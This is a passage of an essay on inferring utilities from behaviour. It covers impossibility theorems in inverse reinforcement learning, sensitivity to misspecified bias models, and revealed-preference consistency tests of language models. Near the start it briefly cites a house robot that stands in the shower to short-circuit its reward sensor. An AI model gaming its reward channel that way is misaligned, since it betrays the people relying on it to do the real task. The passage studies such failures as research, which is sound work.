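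Knowing the kind of distortion isn't always enough to recover an agent's utilities from its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies agents whose way of discounting future rewards can make them change their plans over time. Their behaviour doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to determine which policy would be best for them.

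### Half of the worst possible regret

Suppose an engineer builds a replacement for a system without knowing the system's true reward function. The replacement's *regret* is how much true reward its policy loses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy the engineer chooses, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret any policy could have. The engineer can't dismiss that reward function, because the system's behaviour doesn't rule out any.

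Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied agents that receive false reports of their reward, such as a house robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. Their proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image.

Suppose a task has 12 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Under reward function R, the best policy earns 10, the worst earns 2, and the engineer's policy earns 7, so its regret is 3. Under the mirror-image reward function, 1 − R, the engineer's policy earns 12 − 7 = 5. The policy that was worst under R is now the best and earns 12 − 2 = 10, so the engineer's regret is 5. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 8, the gap between the best and the worst, so at least one of them is 4 or more. Choosing the R with the largest gap gives the theorem.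 A cautious engineer could choose a policy that earns 6 under both reward functions, but its regret would be 4 either way.

Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, because allowing every possible corruption removes any connection between the reported reward and the true one. A theorem that allows every possible planner is unsurprising for a similar reason. One referee at NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, saw little novelty in their planner theorem and advised them to put more emphasis on their second result, about simplicity.

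### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, yet choosing a simple one usually gives a sensible result. An observer might hope to find the true reward function in the same way, by choosing the simplest pair of reward function and distortion that fits the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They give three *degenerate* pairs that fit any policy.

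| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The agent wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Everything the agent does is exactly what it wants |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Everything the agent does is exactly what it wants to avoid |

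These pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. A program that outputs a compatible pair becomes a program for the policy with one more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function. A program for the policy becomes a program for a degenerate pair with a few more instructions. For the greedy pair, they say to maximise immediate reward and to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy would do. Write K for complexity and c for the length of all these extra instructions. Then, for every compatible pair (p, R), including the true one,

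K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

In a talk about the result, Armstrong gives "humans are fully rational" as a typical example of the simplest explanations of human behaviour. This explanation is the greedy pair, and it resembles the view that consistent choices are enough to reveal a utility. The main difference is that Armstrong and Mindermann's reward functions can value the same action differently in different states, so a greedy agent can want (5, 2) one week and (2, 5) the next. In a revealed preference test, the utility has to rank bundles the same way every week, so no greedy pair fits data that violate GARP, although the indifferent pair still does.

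The second part of the argument concerns reversal. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so the reversed pair produces the same policy. Turning a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs. However detailed an observer's account of a system's desires and biases may be, an account with exactly the opposite desires therefore fits equally well and is about equally simple. An observer might recognise a degenerate pair by its crudeness, but the reversed pair is as rich as the original.

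Favouring simpler explanations counts against the reversed pair only if the true pair is the one without the extra minus signs. Under the usual way of turning complexity into probability, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, so 10 extra bits would make the reversed pair about a thousand times less likely. But a program can equally well store a table of rewards and look for the maximum, or store a table of negated rewards and look for the minimum. Reading the second program's table as the agent's rewards gives the reversed pair, and neither program needs to be longer.

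Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also penalise slow programs, but these need not exclude the greedy pair. A simple greedy planner runs the policy once for every available action to find the one with a reward of 1, but a planner that has access to the reward function's code can detect the policy inside it and run it only once. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward function to be equally complex, but a pair could meet this requirement by using the indifferent solution in some states and the greedy solution in others.

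### Is the true pair more complex than the behaviour?

All of this depends on the programming language. A language could express the true pair in one character and require enormous programs for every other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as negation and finding a maximum have short programs. This is a mild requirement, though nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language.

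A more serious gap is that the inequality shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum. The true pair could also be close to the minimum, or could even be the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is considerably more complex, and they give three arguments for this.

1. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would have to say exactly how much stronger.
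2. Judgements of rationality differ between cultures and individuals, and even for one person on different occasions. Any particular pair therefore includes many choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.
3. People have been trying to explain human rationality for thousands of years and haven't found a simple method for separating preferences from errors.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so behaviour can't be enough to infer them.

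The arguments show that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the policy. If a planner and a reward function did produce the behaviour, the shortest program for the policy might compute and combine them. The degenerate pairs would then contain the true pair and be slightly longer. The true pair could also carry more information than the policy without being more complex. Similarly, the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe imply what would have happened in other circumstances, which a list of actual events doesn't, yet they could still be the shortest way to generate that list.

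One of the NIPS referees also asked for more rigorous support for the claim that biases are complex even when the policy is known, and found the reply convincing. The claim is still a conjecture, though a plausible one for people, whose brains probably don't have separate compartments for wanting and planning. The reversal argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on this claim. Even if the shortest program did compute a planner and a reward function, the observer would need a reason to treat high numbers in the program as marking what the agent wants rather than what it wants to avoid.

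*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses Occam's razor to argue for a more radical view, that people act by completing patterns learned from their social environment and that behaving rationally is one of the scripts they learn. The paper presents this theory as simpler than explanations based on preferences because it needs no separate utility function for each context. If the theory is right, an observer who chooses the simplest explanation of behaviour will find no true utility.

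### Why people agree about mistakes

People constantly infer what others want, and their conclusions often agree. If a shopper picks up salt instead of sugar and later complains that the cake is ruined, observers don't conclude that the shopper wanted a salty cake. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, because the observers saw only behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too. If the witnesses agree, they must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and they can't have learned all of these by observing behaviour. An observer of an AI system needs these normative assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will let the observer infer the rest. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that if an AI already understands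 human concepts, it might be enough to tell it to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true.

This reply explains how people can agree despite the theorem, but it doesn't show that their shared assumptions are correct. The same evolved habits of interpretation could lead everyone to the same mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison fits if calling a choice a mistake means that the agent ought to have chosen differently, but it fits less well if a utility is a real internal state, as mentalists believe. In that case, the premise needed to infer utility from behaviour is a fact about how that state produces behaviour, and we might learn it from evidence other than behaviour.

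Armstrong's later writing leans towards the first interpretation. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares attributing preferences to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. The purpose of Armstrong's stance is instead to work out someone's preferences so that we can satisfy them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why this matters. If two physical theories make identical predictions about everything, which one we use makes no practical difference. Two sets of preferences can also make identical predictions, but someone who acts on the wrong set may do the opposite of what the agent wants.

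### When the subject is an AI system

The theorem applies unchanged to AI systems. An experimenter can copy a language model, reset it and test it on millions of menus, and so get much closer to knowing its full policy than anyone could with a person. But by the theorem, even the full policy can't separate utility from distortion without an assumption about the planner. The usual assumptions are also harder to justify for a language model than for a person. People interpret one another using a long shared history and their own experience of wanting things. A language model has learned to write like a person, but this doesn't show that its errors are like a person's.

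The main difference is that an observer can inspect an AI system's internal workings, which the theorem doesn't cover. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the value of this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which fits two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

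Her decision fits both explanations, but an observer who could see her algorithm could tell them apart. One version of the algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The observer would still have to know that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. A neural network has no such labels, so the observer would have to work out what its internal quantities mean.

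According to The Decoder, the philosopher David Chalmers traces the interpretation of AI systems back to two earlier proposals. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who works only from a subject's observable behaviour and speech, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter much fuller access to the physical facts. The theorem is a problem for Davidson's interpreter, who needs a normative assumption, the *principle of charity*, which says to read the subject as largely reasonable. Lewis's interpreter has more evidence but still needs principles that connect physical states to desires.

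Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that researchers can read desires directly from a language model's internals. They argue that current methods for doing so are too fragile and that interpretation has to be grounded in behaviour. If they are right, internal evidence can't simply replace an assumption about the planner, because researchers would rely on behaviour to label the internal states. Internal and behavioural evidence could still support each other. For example, if a model's internal estimate of a product's quality rises whenever a best-seller badge appears, the observer can exclude explanations in which the badge affects only the final step from judgement to choice. The observer still can't tell whether the higher estimate is a mistake.

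Another response is to observe the system on tasks where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone is insufficient and uses such tasks to learn how to infer rewards from behaviour. This is easy to do with a language model, because an experimenter can tell it exactly what to maximise and record how its choices fall short. But applying the results to the model's own utility requires assuming that the model pursues its own goals with the same distortions as the goals it is given. A model could perfectly follow an instruction to buy the cheapest product, yet still be swayed by a badge when nobody has given it a goal.

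## How far wrong an assumed distortion can be

An observer who needs an assumption to separate utility from distortion has to know how accurate that assumption must be. Some researchers argue that estimates of what a system values improve steadily as models of its errors improve. Others have proved that a tiny error in the model can make the estimate badly wrong.

The earlier system that overvalues computing time is a favourable case. It acts on weights of 0.8 and 0.2 when the true weights are equal, so the distortion multiplies the relative weight of computing time by 4. An observer who knows that the distortion multiplies this weight, but not by how much, must assume a factor and divide the observed relative weight by it.

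| Assumed factor | Inferred weights, hours to batches | What a replacement with these weights buys at prices (1, 1) | Share of budget wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no distortion) | 4 to 1 | (9.6, 2.4) | 20% |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | (8, 4) | 6% |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | (6, 6) | 0% |
| 8 | 1 to 2 | (4, 8) | 6% |
| 16 | 1 to 4 | (2.4, 9.6) | 20% |

An observer who assumes a factor of 2 concludes that hours matter more, and one who assumes 8 concludes that batches do. Every corrected dataset satisfies GARP, so the test can't show which factor is right. But any factor between 1 and 16 leads to less waste than no correction. The direction of the distortion matters more than its exact strength. An observer who thought the distortion divided the weight of hours by 4 would infer weights of 16 to 1, and the replacement would waste more than half its budget.

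### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much error an observer can tolerate when inferring a reward function from a policy. A *behavioural model* is the planner the observer assumes, equivalent to a distortion model with only one distortion. The observer assumes the model f, but the system follows g. If the true reward function is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and picks a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R).

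The *ambiguity* of f is its grouping of reward functions that lead to the same policy. An observer can't distinguish the members of a group even when f is correct. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R′) = g(R), the reward functions R′ and R are equivalent.
2. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
3. Any two reward functions that lead to the same policy under f are equivalent.
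4. f and g are different.

"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The table gives the results for the three most widely used models. Q is the expected total reward from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards.

| Assumed model | Behaviour it describes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
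|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Takes only the best actions | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ) | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Maximises reward plus α times a measure of its own randomness | A wrong α, and others with no simple description | A wrong α |

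If an observer assumes the optimal model, f, any error in that assumption can lead to the wrong reward functions. When f reports every optimal action in each state, each policy corresponds to exactly one group of equivalent reward functions. If the policies actually came from a model g and the observer still always inferred the right group, g would have to produce the same policies as f, so g would be f. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model can be partly wrong about the distortion and still infer the right group, because many different policies make the same actions most likely.

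An error in the *temperature* β is harmless because it affects only the scale of the result, as with the costs that Yamin and colleagues inferred. An observer who assumes half the true β infers rewards that are twice as large as the true ones but in the right proportions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact and adds a guarantee for a system that, in every environment, acts on a reward function close to its true one. With enough data, the inferred reward function performs about as well in a new environment as the system itself would, though it retains the error in the reward function the system acts on.

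The Boltzmann model's condition that the best actions are the most likely ones excludes many of the distortions in earlier sections. A sales cue that makes a system pick its worst task 90% of the time violates it. So does overvaluing computing time, because the system is then most likely to buy a bundle that isn't the best one.

### Why a slightly wrong discount rate can be fatal

None of the three models tolerates an error in the *discount rate*, the number by which a system multiplies a reward for each step of delay. They also don't tolerate errors in the environment's *dynamics*, the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved only that such errors prevent exact recovery, and presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct result.

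Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this presumption was wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rankings. If the assumed discount rate differs from the real one at all, none of the three models can guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. At that distance, the two functions are almost unrelated.

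A version of their three-state example shows why. An agent can submit a job directly or run a check first. It values direct submission at 1 and everything else at 0, with a discount rate of 0.9, so it favours submitting directly.

Suppose the observer assumes a discount rate of 0.89. The true rewards fit the agent's behaviour, but so do these:

- 1 for submitting directly
- −178 for running the check
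- 200 for submitting after the check.

At the assumed rate, the route through the check is worth −178 + 0.89 × 200 = 0, as it should be. At the real rate, it is worth −178 + 0.9 × 200 = 2, which is more than 1. An engineer who gives these rewards to a replacement with the correct discount rate will build a system that prefers to run the check first.

Moving reward between steps like this is called *potential shaping*. The added amounts cancel at only one discount rate. The closer the assumed rate is to the true one, the larger these amounts must be to change the preferred route. With an assumed rate of 0.899, they would have to exceed about 1,000. The theorem allows this because it places no limit on the size of rewards.

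If the engineer repeats the mistake and builds a replacement that also discounts at 0.89, the replacement will submit directly, just as the original does. The error causes trouble when the engineer uses the inferred rewards in a system with a different discount rate. The theorem requires that actions affect which state comes next, so it applies to an agent that manages a project over several weeks but not to a single choice from a menu.

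Wrong dynamics cause a similar problem. Suppose a robot moves on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to take it one square straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, so the robot behaves the same under both. If the grid dries and every step goes straight, the robot goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

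An observer can avoid these examples by restricting the possible reward functions. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, and not on where the robot lands, a reversal can no longer go undetected in the slippery grid. In the job example, ruling out rewards hundreds of times larger than the difference between the two routes would be enough. But Skalse and Abate point out that the restriction helps only if the system's true reward function satisfies it.

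They also prove that small errors of other kinds can reverse the result. A Boltzmann system with β = 1 that values A at 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25% of the time. If it valued B at 0.01 more, it would pick A 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the assumed model can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This would matter little in a single choice between A and B, but the distance measure compares rankings and ignores how large the differences in value are. Requiring all reward functions to have the same overall size doesn't help, because potential shaping can add large amounts that cancel out.

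### The case for roughly correct models

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They did find a case in which an arbitrarily small distortion causes a very large error in the inferred reward, but this distortion has to fall on exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. In their example, the options are numbers between 0 and 1, and the distortion makes the system vastly more likely to choose from a tiny interval around the one number in the dataset. There is no reason to expect an ordinary bias to line up with the data like this.

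Their main theorem covers better-behaved cases. Let θ be the list of numbers that specifies the true reward function, and θ′ the observer's estimate. Then

expected value of ‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) D,

where D is the average difference between the real policy and the assumed one, measured by *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution predicts another. The constant c is larger when choices respond more sharply to θ. As the model improves, D falls and so does the limit on the error.

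The theorem requires the policies to be *strongly log-concave* in θ. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition, and warn that an observer who wrongly assumes the condition holds could make a catastrophic error without noticing.

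They also derive a limit on D when the only error is in the discount rate. For four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is about 7.3. D is only 1.4 when the observer expects all four actions to be equally likely but the system always takes the same one. The theorem therefore guarantees very little, even though the discount rate is almost right.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In simulated grids with agents that were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping, the error in the inferred reward was small when the assumed policy was close to the real one. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers used this play to infer where the landing pad was, and the estimate steadily improved as they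 moved the assumed policy from near-optimal play towards one trained to imitate the players.

These results don't contradict the theorems of Skalse and Abate. Each experiment had one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the observer couldn't add −178 at one step and 200 at the next. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two reward functions with similar parameters can rank policies very differently. Both objections are sound for reward functions in general, but they have less force when a utility has a few parameters with known meanings, like the weights on hours and batches. The error an observer can tolerate in the distortion therefore depends largely on what they already know about the utility.

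### The right kind of distortion with the wrong strength

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested whether an observer needs to know the exact strength of a bias or only its type. They simulated agents with known rewards and biases so that they could check the observer's answers, which they couldn't do with real people because nobody knows their true rewards. In one set of environments, the observer had to choose among 64 possible reward functions.

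Observers who assumed an agent was Boltzmann-rational when it had some other bias sometimes did worse than if they had ignored its behaviour. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. An observer who thinks the agent considered both will conclude that the distant reward isn't much larger.

In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. These results agree with the Cobb-Douglas example, where even a factor that is wrong by half removes most of the waste.

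A bias can even help an observer who models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all of them, so its behaviour supplied almost none of the information needed to identify its reward function. A driver that planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if its reward function gave speed enough weight, and its behaviour supplied about half of that information.

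Being wrong about which options a person could have chosen can be more serious. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers this kind of error. Suppose a shopper buys the more expensive of two products because they can't properly assess the cheaper one. An observer who doesn't realise this will infer a taste for the expensive product's flashy packaging. In the worst case, the observer mistakes the best available choice for the worst and infers the opposite of the true reward function. Other errors about the available options do much less harm, so an unsure observer could deliberately err in the safer direction.

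### Learning the distortion from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how an agent plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour.

The agents moved around simulated 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Five agents had systematic biases. One was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. The other two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, and only one of them took its future bias into account when planning. The researchers added an unbiased agent and a noisy version of each of the six, for twelve in total.

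Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem implies that this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that each agent plans the same way across similar tasks, and tried two methods that each add another assumption. In the first, the observer knows the true rewards in some tasks. The network learned from 7,000 such tasks before inferring rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the agent is close to optimal. The network learned to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted its planning and its reward estimates together.

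The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner obtained using the inferred rewards. The last row gives the result when an exact calculation designed for an optimal agent replaces the neural network.

| Observer's method | Average over all 12 agents | Overconfident agent | Noisy overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.5% | 7.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational agent | 79.7% | 70.7% | 84.1% |
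| Learn the bias, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 82.1% | 79.2% |
| Learn the bias, assuming near-optimality | 86.4% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Assume an optimal agent, with exact planning | 71.9% | 97.5% | 8.7% |

Learning the bias did better on average than assuming a fixed one. Shah and colleagues still concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. This was true for the agents without noise, where exact planning always did best. But exact planning failed badly on some noisy agents, and its average was well below those of both learning methods.

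The scores also somewhat understate errors in the inferred rewards. An agent in these grids can do well by finding the best square and staying there, so an observer can get most of the other rewards wrong and still score highly.

One test removed the initial training on optimal agents. The inferred rewards obtained only 2.6% of the maximum on average. For the unbiased agent, this version still predicted 72.4% of actions in new grids, compared with 63.6% when the network started from optimal planning. The exact planner predicted only 25.7%, although its inferred rewards obtained 98.1% of the maximum. Exact prediction is difficult because several actions are often equally good, but an observer who picked the method with the best predictions would have ended up with nearly useless rewards.

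Later work has improved parts of this approach but still needs assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* cites several methods that improve the estimate by learning how a person falls short of optimal behaviour, but notes that they all assume the person's policy stays fixed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) first estimates the policy with standard machine-learning methods and then calculates a reward function from it. If the behavioural model is wrong, the calculation still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be the agent's.

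*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about its environment. The paper's approach is to identify which actions remain possible under all the accounts of those beliefs that fit the agent's behaviour, rather than to find the one correct account. This is useful for judging safety in a new setting, where the observer may care more about what the system might do than about why.

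### Testing the views with a planted utility

These results count most against the view that consistent choices are enough to recover utilities, because assuming no distortion can be worse than making no inference. The view that inconsistencies are limited errors is easier to defend when the best option remains the most likely choice. Those who estimate a distortion can claim that a rough correction often helps, if they have the right type of distortion and a restricted set of possible utilities.

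Even weak restrictions on the distortion can be surprisingly informative. In the Cobb-Douglas example, an observer who knows only that the distortion multiplies the weight of hours by at least 2.1 can conclude that (6, 6) is truly better than (9.6, 2.4), without knowing an upper limit on the factor. The learning method also did better when the rewards on some tasks were known, which supports the view that extra data can replace assumptions. But it still had to assume that the agent plans in the same way on the other tasks, as we would expect from the impossibility theorem.

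An experiment with a language model could measure how often the worst cases arise. One team would train the model to follow a known utility, check that its choices follow it, and then add a known distortion. A second team would try to recover the utility from the choices. Some of its members would see only the choices, some would also be told the type of distortion, and some would be told the type and a strength that was wrong by 1%, 10% or a factor of 2. The first team would then remove the distortion and measure how much true utility each estimate lost on new tasks.

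The experiment should include both single purchases with two unknown weights and many-step projects with a separate unknown reward at each step. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that losses in the purchases would grow gradually with the error. Skalse and Abate's theorems allow for sudden, large losses in the projects, especially if the new tasks use a different discount rate. If those losses were rare under ordinary estimation methods, a roughly correct distortion model would be good enough for many purposes. If they were common, observers would need to restrict the possible utilities before refining their model of the distortion.

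## Whether the choices of present AI systems fit a stable utility

Most experiments on language models have no planted utility to check the results against. Researchers give a model a series of choices and test whether any stable utility fits the options it picks. The result depends heavily on how they present the choices.

### Budget experiments with GPT-3.5

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, GPT-3.5, the model that then powered ChatGPT, divided 100 points between two goods. Each dataset consisted of 25 such tasks with different prices, and the researchers collected 100 datasets for each of four pairs of goods. They also ran the experiment on 347 people and repeated it with two changes in presentation. The table gives the average CCEI.

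| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original presentation, which told GPT-3.5 how many units one point would buy, between 81 and 95 of the 100 datasets in each row contained no revealed preference violation. The reworded version instead gave the number of points one unit would cost, leaving every budget unchanged. GPT-3.5 became less consistent when prices were reworded or options were shown as a list. People did too, but to a lesser extent. The researchers suggest that the model used phrases common in its training text, such as an even split when the wording of prices was unfamiliar,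 or "all or nothing" when it saw a list.

The utilities fitted to the original choices are a further reason for caution. In all four rows, the model's utility had almost exactly equal weights on the two goods and nearly the same curvature. It was close to √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts of the two goods. People's weights on one of the goods ranged from 0.51 to 0.74.

An agent with the utility √a + √b divides its points between goods A and B in proportion to how many units of each good a point buys. If a point buys 3 units of A or 1 unit of B, the agent spends 75 points on A and 25 on B. A short program could follow this rule without information about what the goods are, and its CCEI would be 1. GPT-3.5 may not have worked this way, but its near-perfect scores are only weak evidence that it valued meat, tomatoes and a stranger's income.

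### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews accepts that this experiment had enough power for its purpose, but expects GARP to be more demanding in richer settings than two goods and a limited number of budgets. But random spending satisfies GARP more easily as the number of goods grows, by Crawford and Tian's theorem, so an experimenter who adds goods also needs many more budgets. Language models make the extra budgets easy to collect.

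Andrews proposes using violations as an evaluation score and a training penalty. The penalty would be 1 − CCEI, so nobody would have to supply correct answers. Ties in cost can hide a violation from the CCEI, but Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the model spends its whole budget and responds only to the current prices. Andrews also proposes describing each problem in several ways and counting conflicting answers as violations, which would penalise the sensitivity to wording that GPT-3.5 showed.

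This training would make a consistency test less informative about the trained model. The earlier system puts a weight of 0.8 on whichever good is more expensive, although its true weights are equal. With 12 credits at prices (2, 1) and (1, 2), its penalty is 0.2. The penalty reaches zero once the weight falls to two-thirds. The system then buys (4, 4) at both sets of prices, although its true utility favours (3, 6) at the first and (6, 3) at the second.

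Budgets with prices closer together would expose more of this distortion. But the penalty would also be zero if training taught the system to always put a weight of 0.8 on computing time, and the observer would then lose the only sign that something was wrong. Andrews points out more generally that a coherent model may have a terrible utility, and presents the penalty as a complement to other training signals.

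### A test for moral opinions

The assumption that more is better suits money and food, but not a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", where a respondent's ideal answer may be in the middle. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied a method for such cases, the *priced survey*, to 39 models available in October 2024. The models rated five statements from 0 to 5, including that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm and that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits.

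Each model answered freely once and then 160 more times under constraints. In a constrained round, the points from the five answers had to total exactly 12, with one answer's points counted double. More agreement with one statement therefore required less agreement with another. Points could also be counted down from the top of a scale, so that a 4 counted as one point and a 0 as five. There are 32 ways to choose which end of each of the five scales to count from, and five choices of which answer to double, which makes 160 rounds.

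Seror (2024), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, adapts Afriat's theorem to this design. Let q_r be the answers in round r and y the unknown ideal. Let a_r be the prices, with a minus sign for each scale that starts at the top. A concave utility with an ideal point fits the answers if and only if there are a point y, utilities U_r, a highest utility U_0 and multipliers λ_r, positive or negative, that satisfy

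- U_s ≤ U_r + λ_r a_r·(q_s − q_r),
- U_s ≤ U_0,
- U_0 ≤ U_r + λ_r a_r·(y − q_r)

for every pair of rounds r and s. The ideal enters the system like an extra observation that ranks above all the others.

Any answers satisfy these inequalities under total indifference, where every λ is zero and every U is equal. To make the model testable, Seror also requires that the slope of the utility at each observed answer, λ_r a_r, not point away from the ideal on any question, and that it point towards the ideal overall unless the answer is already ideal. Answers from rounds with different starting ends then gradually narrow down where the ideal is. In a survey that asked 469 French respondents two policy questions, a single ideal point fitted an average of 82% of each person's constrained answers.

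The study of language models used a simpler test, applying GARP within each round's system of costs. It set the starting ends so that the model's unconstrained answer always lay beyond the constraint. In effect, the model's stated opinion determined which direction counted as better.

Seror compared each model's CCEI with the scores of 1,000 simulated agents that picked at random from the same options.

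| Share of random agents that the model beat | Models |
|---|---|
| At least 99% | Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental version), Claude 3 Sonnet |
| 95% to 99% | GPT-4 (preview version), Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen1.5 110B, Mixtral 8x22B |
| 90% to 95% | Mistral Large 2, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Less than 90% | The other 30 |

If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have beaten 95% of the random agents. Seven did, so some of them were probably not choosing at random. Seror concludes that these seven acted as if they had approximately stable moral preferences, which seems too strong. All seven violated GARP, and the lowest CCEI among them was about 0.33. The design may explain part of this inconsistency, since each round offered only 100 randomly drawn combinations of answers and a model's favourite might not have been among them.

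The fitted ideals are also hard to interpret. They ranged from 2.2 to 3.06 across the seven models, close to the neutral point of 2.5. Random picks would probably give similar estimates, because the constraints approach each scale from both ends. Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to every question when it was free to choose, yet its fitted ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror mentions self-censorship as a possible reason, but noise in the constrained answers would have the same effect.

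### Choosing a task and then doing it

The models in those experiments never received the meat or lived with the policy. The 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested had to start the task they picked. The researchers ran three experiments:

- Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors.
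- Models chose which of two questions to answer. There were 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 artificial ones.
- Models chose between two work assignments from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations.

Among jobs requiring the same amount of output, models generally chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, and this gap was larger for more capable models. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgements. Among sectors of work, they ranked professional, scientific and technical services highest and real estate lowest. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 for types of question and 0.53 for sectors of work.

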